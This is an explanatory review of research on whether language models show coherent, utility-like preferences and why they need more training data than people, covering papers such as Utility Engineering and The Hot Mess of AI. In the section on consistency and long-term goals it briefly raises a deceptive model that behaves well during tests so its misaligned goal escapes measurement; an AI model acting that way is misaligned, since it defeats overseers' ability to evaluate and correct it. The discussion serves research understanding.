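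According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, a money-pump argument shows that an otherwise rational agent with such preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even if it knew in advance which choices it would face. This doesn't show that anyone will put the agent in that situation. *There are no coherence theorems* objects to a stronger claim, common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy the conditions for having a utility function. Money-pump conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on possibly false assumptions about how the agent chooses.

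Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome with $10 of spending money to the same holiday without it, but has no preference between either of these and a holiday in Oslo. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give both Rome holidays the same utility as Oslo, and therefore as each other. Someone might try to swap the agent's Rome holiday with $10 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without the money, leaving it $10 worse off. The agent can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It can refuse the second swap without going against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer Rome without the money to Oslo.

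The same policy would stop the fruit trades after the first swap, but the agent would be left with a quince even though it prefers the pear. The money pump is therefore a better argument against circular preferences than against incomplete ones.

### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have anything like a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they gave a model two outcomes and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They showed the outcomes in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a program chose the most informative pairs to ask about.

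They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the following formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's, and their standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better these means and standard deviations predict choices that were not used to fit them, the more the model behaves as if it had one utility function.

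Across 23 models, from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the predictions became steadily more accurate with scale. The chance of a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce one 25% of the time. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes.

Results for newer models are similar. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single utility ranking predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models and four subjects. Model size made little visible difference. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, averaged 93.6%, while the other six ranged from 93.4% to 95.6%.

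### Do the questions create the preferences?

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from such answers that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries using rating scales. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

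Other models also give neutral answers when allowed to. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. They gave one of these answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases when asked directly for their preferences.

Forcing models to choose therefore makes them look more decided than they are. But the neutral answers don't prove that the forced ones are meaningless. GPT-4o may still favor some lives over others when it must allocate something scarce, even if training taught it to say that all lives are equal.

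The order of the options also affects models' choices. When they have no clear preference, some models answer "A" in both orders, and others answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, which treats these answers as indifference. The utility function then predicts other choices much better, which supports their interpretation.

Averaging can also hide inconsistent choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity, at six levels of severity. Each model made a set of choices at each level in both orders of presentation, giving 60 sets. In 36 of them, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Random choices would fit one in only about 1 in 400 sets, although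 a habit of picking the first option can also produce a consistent ranking. The model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets.

Reversing the order changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be small, since swapping two nearly tied principles counts as a change. Others were large. In one set, Grok moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

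When Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity and order, four of the five models had almost the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Chooses X over Y | Chooses Y over Z | Chooses X over Z | Majority preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
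| Original order | 90% | 90% | 30% | circular |
| Reversed order | 30% | 30% | 90% | circular |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | X, then Y, then Z |

Mazeika and colleagues averaged their held-out choices over both orders as well, so accurate predictions don't rule out an effect like this.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found the same mix of consistent and inconsistent choices when 12 models chose between investments with stated returns and risks. After correction for the position of the options, the models scored between 0.857 and 1 for transitivity, where 1 means no circular preferences. But most of them strongly favoured one position when the two investments were identical. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others also changed the odds between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no such effect, the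 larger model scored lower in three families: 0.76 against 0.92 for Llama 3.1, 0.32 against 0.64 for Qwen 3, and 0.30 against 0.59 for GPT-4o. The third investment mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, and rarely changed which one it preferred.

### Better versions of the same outcome

A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it instead prefers B to the improved version, but the improved version to A, its preferences are circular. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* on 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

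| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 set-ups was 59.5%. Consistency didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, since Mini did better than the full model in both modes. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 sizes but made GLM-4.5 worse.

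When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better. The test is strict, because a single dip fails the whole comparison. A model with an independent 8% chance of a dip at each of the six steps would pass only 61% of comparisons. A model can also pass by ignoring the improvements, for example by always choosing the other statement. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little from version to version, so the score may overstate how consistent its values are.

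### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency through mistakes. They gave each model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

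On coding tasks, they scored each automatic test as passed or failed. For a single test, the arithmetic works out as follows:

| Passes the test | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The better model varies as much as the worse one and makes far fewer errors, but its error-incoherence is nine times as high. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the related objection that a model with almost no error can still score as extremely incoherent. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model usually behaves erratically.

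Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on problems where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that sorting questions by the length of the reasoning does not show what causes the incoherence. Harder questions tend to take longer, for instance, so difficulty could be the cause.

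Hägele and colleagues partly address this with a second comparison, which splits the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Differences between questions can't explain this, but a model may also reason for longer because an attempt has already gone wrong. When models were given a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning doesn't seem to cause the randomness by itself. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence more. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

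The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights, larger models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

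### Consistency, accuracy and long-term goals

These findings conflict less than they seem to. If a model picks the better of any two options 70% of the time, its averaged choices form a perfect ranking, yet three in ten individual choices contradict it. Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured the pattern in the averages, using questions with one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much individual answers varied on long problems with known solutions. The two lines of work do disagree if "coherence emerges with scale" is meant as a general law. The claim holds for how well a utility function fits the choices of the 23 models from 2025 and earlier, but not for the improved outcomes in the GPT-5.4 family or for errors on the hardest questions.

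Neither kind of consistency guarantees accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no variance at all.

Consistency doesn't show that a model pursues long-term goals, either. Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, but their coding agents worked on assigned tasks for at most an hour each. A critic objected that the paper assumes away deceptive AI. Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but a model that behaves well during tests makes no such errors to measure.

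The best evidence that preferences guide behaviour comes from Mazeika and colleagues' open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but naming a painting is only a stated choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour, even though the utilities predicted their stated choices well. Testing for long-term goals would mean checking whether a model keeps working towards the same outcome across many situations, including when nobody has asked it to.

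## How much data do today's systems need to become capable?

A leading language model is trained on roughly 300,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 12. Once trained, it can master some unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. Researchers disagree about whether people learn from less data because they have a better learning algorithm, a larger brain or a better starting point.

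### What systems could do by late 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, puts players into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to work out how each game works and how to win. People can solve all the games. Leading models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, according to its report *ARC-AGI-3*.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard test set-up and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's software (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard set-up (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026) and 100% in the adapted one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026).

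In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These changes tripled an earlier model's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The adapted set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because they remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

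Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. Each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*.

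A proof requires computation but no new observations, since it follows from known definitions and theorems. The mathematical results therefore show how much a trained system can derive from what it has read, but provide little evidence about how much it had to read first.

### Words, sights and sounds

A child hears about 100 million words by age 12, or roughly 130 million tokens. Alibaba trained its open model Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, about 280,000 times as many. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person hears and reads about 200 million by adulthood.

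But children also see, hear and touch things. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have already sent the brain over 50 times as much data as a large text corpus contains. LeCun assumed 80 bits per second for each fibre of the optic nerve. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10, which would make the human retina's output about 10 million bits per second. With 20% more for the second eye, which sees mostly the same scene, and 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12, the total is

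1.2 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits.

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits. On this count the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw bitrate meaningless because most of what people see is redundant. Someone staring at a screen in a room receives nearly the same image every second. Vision models can represent a picture with a few hundred tokens. A child who took in one new 200-token picture every waking second would receive 40 billion tokens by the age of 12, about a thousandth of Qwen 3's corpus. Patel similarly estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Whether the child or the model has received more data therefore depends almost entirely on how one discounts repetition.

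People born blind provide a better test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, estimates that vision supplies over 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. Yet people who are born blind or are deafblind are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. If the amount of data explained human learning, losing nearly all of it should do far more damage. Patel and Gwern make the same argument.

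Sensory experience could still be important. A deafblind child touches things, moves around and gets responses from other people, so a small part of the usual data may be enough if it includes the results of the child's own actions. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That is less convincing, because sign languages are full languages, and a child among fluent signers may see a great deal of signing.

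Children can also choose what to learn next. In theory, a learner that always asks the most informative question can need exponentially less data than one that reads whatever it is given. Gwern accepts that this could account for the whole gap. But children's choices don't look very informative. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and when they explore a new game they seem to act largely at random.

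### What people bring to a new game

Adults who try an unfamiliar task already have a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this prior knowledge helps. In their game, a figure has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They didn't tell the players the goal. They altered the game to hide or contradict familiar cues without changing the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version.

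| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
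| All the visual cues about objects hidden | about 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when the objects were plain blocks. In the last version, people's movements were almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't rely on similar things behaving alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key or a spike.

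To check that the altered games weren't simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Most of the changes didn't affect how quickly the agent learned. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things looked different, probably because its convolutional network processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, with a robot and a princess, people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

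These results show that priors matter a great deal but don't explain the whole gap. In a small first game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures disguised what things were. The reinforcement-learning agent needed about 4 million in both versions. Hiding the cues reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. People could still assume that things fall, that arrow keys move the figure and that games have goals. The remaining advantage could come from such assumptions or from a better way of learning, and the experiment can't separate the two.

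It also can't separate the effects of evolution from those of experience. Infants seem to have a basic notion of objects at two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that this order matches the importance of these priors in their game. Knowledge that appears earlier may be innate, or it may just be easier to learn.

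The genome limits how much evolution can supply directly. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution can't have stored anything like a pretrained network. Evolution could have found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards, such as curiosity, while the learning happens within a lifetime.

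A useful prior can be very short. The assumption behind convolution, for example, takes only a few lines of code. Some animals inherit ready-made skills. Gwern notes that some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a human baby takes over 5,000 hours to crawl. Humans seem to inherit few such skills, at least for movement.

Simulated evolution gives similar results. In Midler's *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks conditioned by a process like natural selection did no better at first than ordinary ones, but they quickly reached optimal performance with further training. Selection had given them a better starting point for learning.

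### Could larger networks need less data?

The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion connections between neurons, while outside estimates for the largest AI models are around 5 to 10 trillion weights. One connection may not be equivalent to one weight, but larger networks learn more from each example, so the brain's size may explain why it needs little data.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described how a language model's loss L depends on its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

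L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where E, A and B are constants. An infinitely large network would remove the middle term, so it could reach the same loss with less data. Patel calculates that it would still need about a tenth as much.

The formula gives this result in three steps:

1. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term, so the size term is 0.82 times the data term.
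2. Without the size term, the data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss returns to its old value.
3. The data term grows by this factor when D shrinks by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

An 8.5-fold saving is tiny compared with a 300,000-fold gap. However, developers often make a model smaller than the formula recommends so that it is cheaper to run. If it is 100 times smaller, its size term is much larger, and the saving from an infinite network rises to about 300-fold. Self-driving cars may need some of their extra data for this reason, because their networks have to fit in the car's computer. In many Teslas, that computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion heavily compressed weights.

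The formula also assumes that the model reads each token only once. People can think about an experience many times, and a network can train on the same text repeatedly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps when computing power is unlimited but data are not. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, the same number Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood.

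With the usual training settings, repeating the training text more times or adding more weights soon stopped helping. The networks began to memorise the text, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Increasing weight decay to as much as about 30 times the usual amount solved this problem, and loss then fell steadily as networks grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks improved the results further.

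| Training method | Estimated best loss per token | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited network size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| The same, averaged over unlimited networks | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The losses use natural logarithms, so a fall from 3.75 to 3.17 means the typical probability of the correct next token rises from about 1 in 43 to 1 in 24. The last column shows how many times more data the usual method would need to reach the same loss.

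The two "unlimited" rows are extrapolations, but the networks that Kim and colleagues trained came fairly close to those values. The best single network had a data efficiency of 2.09, and an average of five networks reached 3.75. A small network with 300 million weights, trained on text generated by eight others, kept 83% of the gain from averaging those eight.

Both changes fit the theory of good priors. Small weights correspond to short programs in Musat's theorem, and averaging several networks resembles a Bayesian mixture. Three networks of 300 million weights did better together than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

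Gains in data efficiency can be larger when a model has already been trained. Kim and colleagues continued training a small Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. Eight such models averaged together scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with an earlier method. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of the gain came from using smaller batches and repeating the data, which raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

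Developers can also generate extra training data from the data they already have. In 2025 Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then added its output to the training text. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. In 2026 Lee and colleagues began a network's training with grids of cells that changed according to random rules. About 160 million tokens of this material prepared the network for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. The grids contain no facts about the world, so the network probably learned how to infer rules.

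Replay has helped even more in games. EfficientZero V2, an agent published in 2024, learns a model of each game, uses it to plan, and trains repeatedly on its own past play. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it scored higher than the human baseline on 15. But it did very badly on some games with rare rewards. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people, who can use what they already know about detectives.

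Byrnes objects that an agent replaying stored experience gets its practice from computation. A person who replays a memory usually stops paying attention to the world, so replay takes time away from new experience. This objection matters when comparing computers with brains, but replay does help an agent learn more from scarce data.

### Does the brain have a better algorithm?

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a compact learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards it as a single, largely uniform learning algorithm that starts with random connections. The genome is too small to specify much more than that, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design later produced farming, science and rockets, which evolution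 could hardly have prepared it for.

A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, although only after many years of other experience. Byrnes argues that no known algorithm could get the equivalent experience from virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he reasons, someone would have used it, because it would be far easier than what self-driving companies do now. A critic replies that such a system might be too large to run on a car's computer.

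Children can also learn more than anyone teaches them. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had not been exposed to any grammatical language created one together, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. The data they received can't explain the grammar they produced, so this is strong evidence of an inductive bias that helps people create language. The case doesn't show whether that bias is specific to language or part of a general learning algorithm.

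Byrnes's argument makes a short algorithm plausible, but not necessarily one that is new or needs little computation. The code that trains a language model can also be short, and a transformer consists of many similar layers, but the result of the training takes up terabytes. Byrnes nevertheless guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system with human abilities from scratch. That guess depends mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and less on how little data people need.

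Gwern doubts that biological neurons have a special advantage. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but none has clearly beaten backpropagation, which networks use to work out how to adjust each weight. The human brain also looks like a larger version of other primates' brains. Byrnes uses the similarity to chimpanzees to argue that the brain's learning algorithm is simple, while Gwern uses it to argue that humans didn't gain a special one. Both could be right if people and chimpanzees share a good algorithm and people run it on a larger brain.

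Gwern suggests that today's networks are too small and are trained on too much data. Developers would instead train networks with trillions of weights on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, using very large updates. These updates would keep the network from settling on a solution that only memorises its data, and could "catapult" it to one that generalises. The network would perform badly until late in training, somewhat like the networks that suddenly learned modular addition.

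This would explain why people remember so little and generalise so well, while a language model can memorise whole pages after reading them once. Gwern points to savants such as Kim Peek, who memorised books as a small child but couldn't explain many common proverbs. These cases fit the idea that memorising and generalising can conflict, but the savants' brain injuries and other conditions make the evidence hard to interpret. Gwern rates the proposal as unlikely.

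Kim and colleagues' results support part of Gwern's idea. Very large networks learned more from a small dataset once training strongly discouraged memorisation. But Kim and colleagues used weight decay to do this, and their larger networks worked best with smaller updates. Their best network had only 1.4 billion weights, far below the size Gwern has in mind, and their extrapolation shows no sudden improvement at larger sizes.

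### How much does one more skill cost?

Comparing an untrained network with a person may be unfair, because the person has already benefited from evolution and childhood. Pretraining makes up for some of that difference, but Patel argues that even pretrained models need far more data than people to learn each additional skill.

AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples, explanations and marking schemes for a single kind of work, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. An educated person needs far fewer teachers to learn a new programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

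This is the best argument that something other than prior knowledge is missing. But the amount of data companies buy doesn't show how little a model could learn from. A company can train a skill once and then use it in billions of conversations, so paying for thousands of examples may be cheaper than finding a method that needs ten. Patel agrees that the inefficiency makes commercial sense.

Defenders of current methods also argue that a trained adult's learning should be compared with a model's in-context learning. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, or follow a project's conventions after seeing a few files. Gwern cites an experiment in which models learned to translate an unknown language from a single grammar book, and another in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of transformers. Gwern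 finds networks about as efficient as people or animals in narrow comparisons like these.

ARC-AGI-3 now provides even stronger evidence of efficient learning. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Each action provides new data, so the model learned more efficiently than most people in the sense the games measure.

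The games are small, though, and their rules are short, whereas a profession takes years to learn and involves thousands of exceptions that no manual lists. The result also doesn't show how much similar material was in the model's training data. What a model learns in context disappears at the end of the task unless someone stores it or trains the weights on it. So Patel's claim is stronger for skills that build up over months than for tasks that a model can work out within one long session.

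### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would teach people and pretrained models the same new skill. Researchers could design a programming language after the models' training had ended, then give both groups the same manual, practice problems and feedback. Some models would learn only in context, while others would also update their weights. If Patel is right, the models should fall behind as the tasks become longer and depend on more earlier lessons, but if prior knowledge explains most of the gap, they should keep up.

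Dubey and colleagues' games could help to measure that prior knowledge. If pretrained models and people depend on similar assumptions, both should slow down in similar ways when familiar cues disappear. If people still learned far more efficiently when neither group could use what it already knew, the likelier explanation would be that people have a better learning algorithm. Removing enough knowledge is difficult, however. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they found the game extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

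Researchers could test whether experience explains a child's abilities by training networks on what one child sees, hears and reads, including the results of the child's actions. If today's methods then produced the same abilities, no undiscovered algorithm would be needed to produce them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might lack an innate prior, enough weights or a good learning rule. Changing one of these at a time, for instance by adding a phase of simulated evolution, would show which mattered.

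Network size is easier to study in isolation. Kim and colleagues could extend their curves by training networks hundreds of times larger on the same 200 million tokens. The experiment would be expensive but needs no new ideas. Patel's calculation implies that the gains will level off, while Gwern's proposal implies a sharp improvement under the right settings.

Byrnes's hypothesis is the hardest to refute, since failing to find an algorithm doesn't show that none exists. It would gain strong support if a small network with random starting weights learned many unrelated subjects from only as much data as a child gets. Automated search for learning rules has produced methods that transfer to new games, but none comes close to that result.
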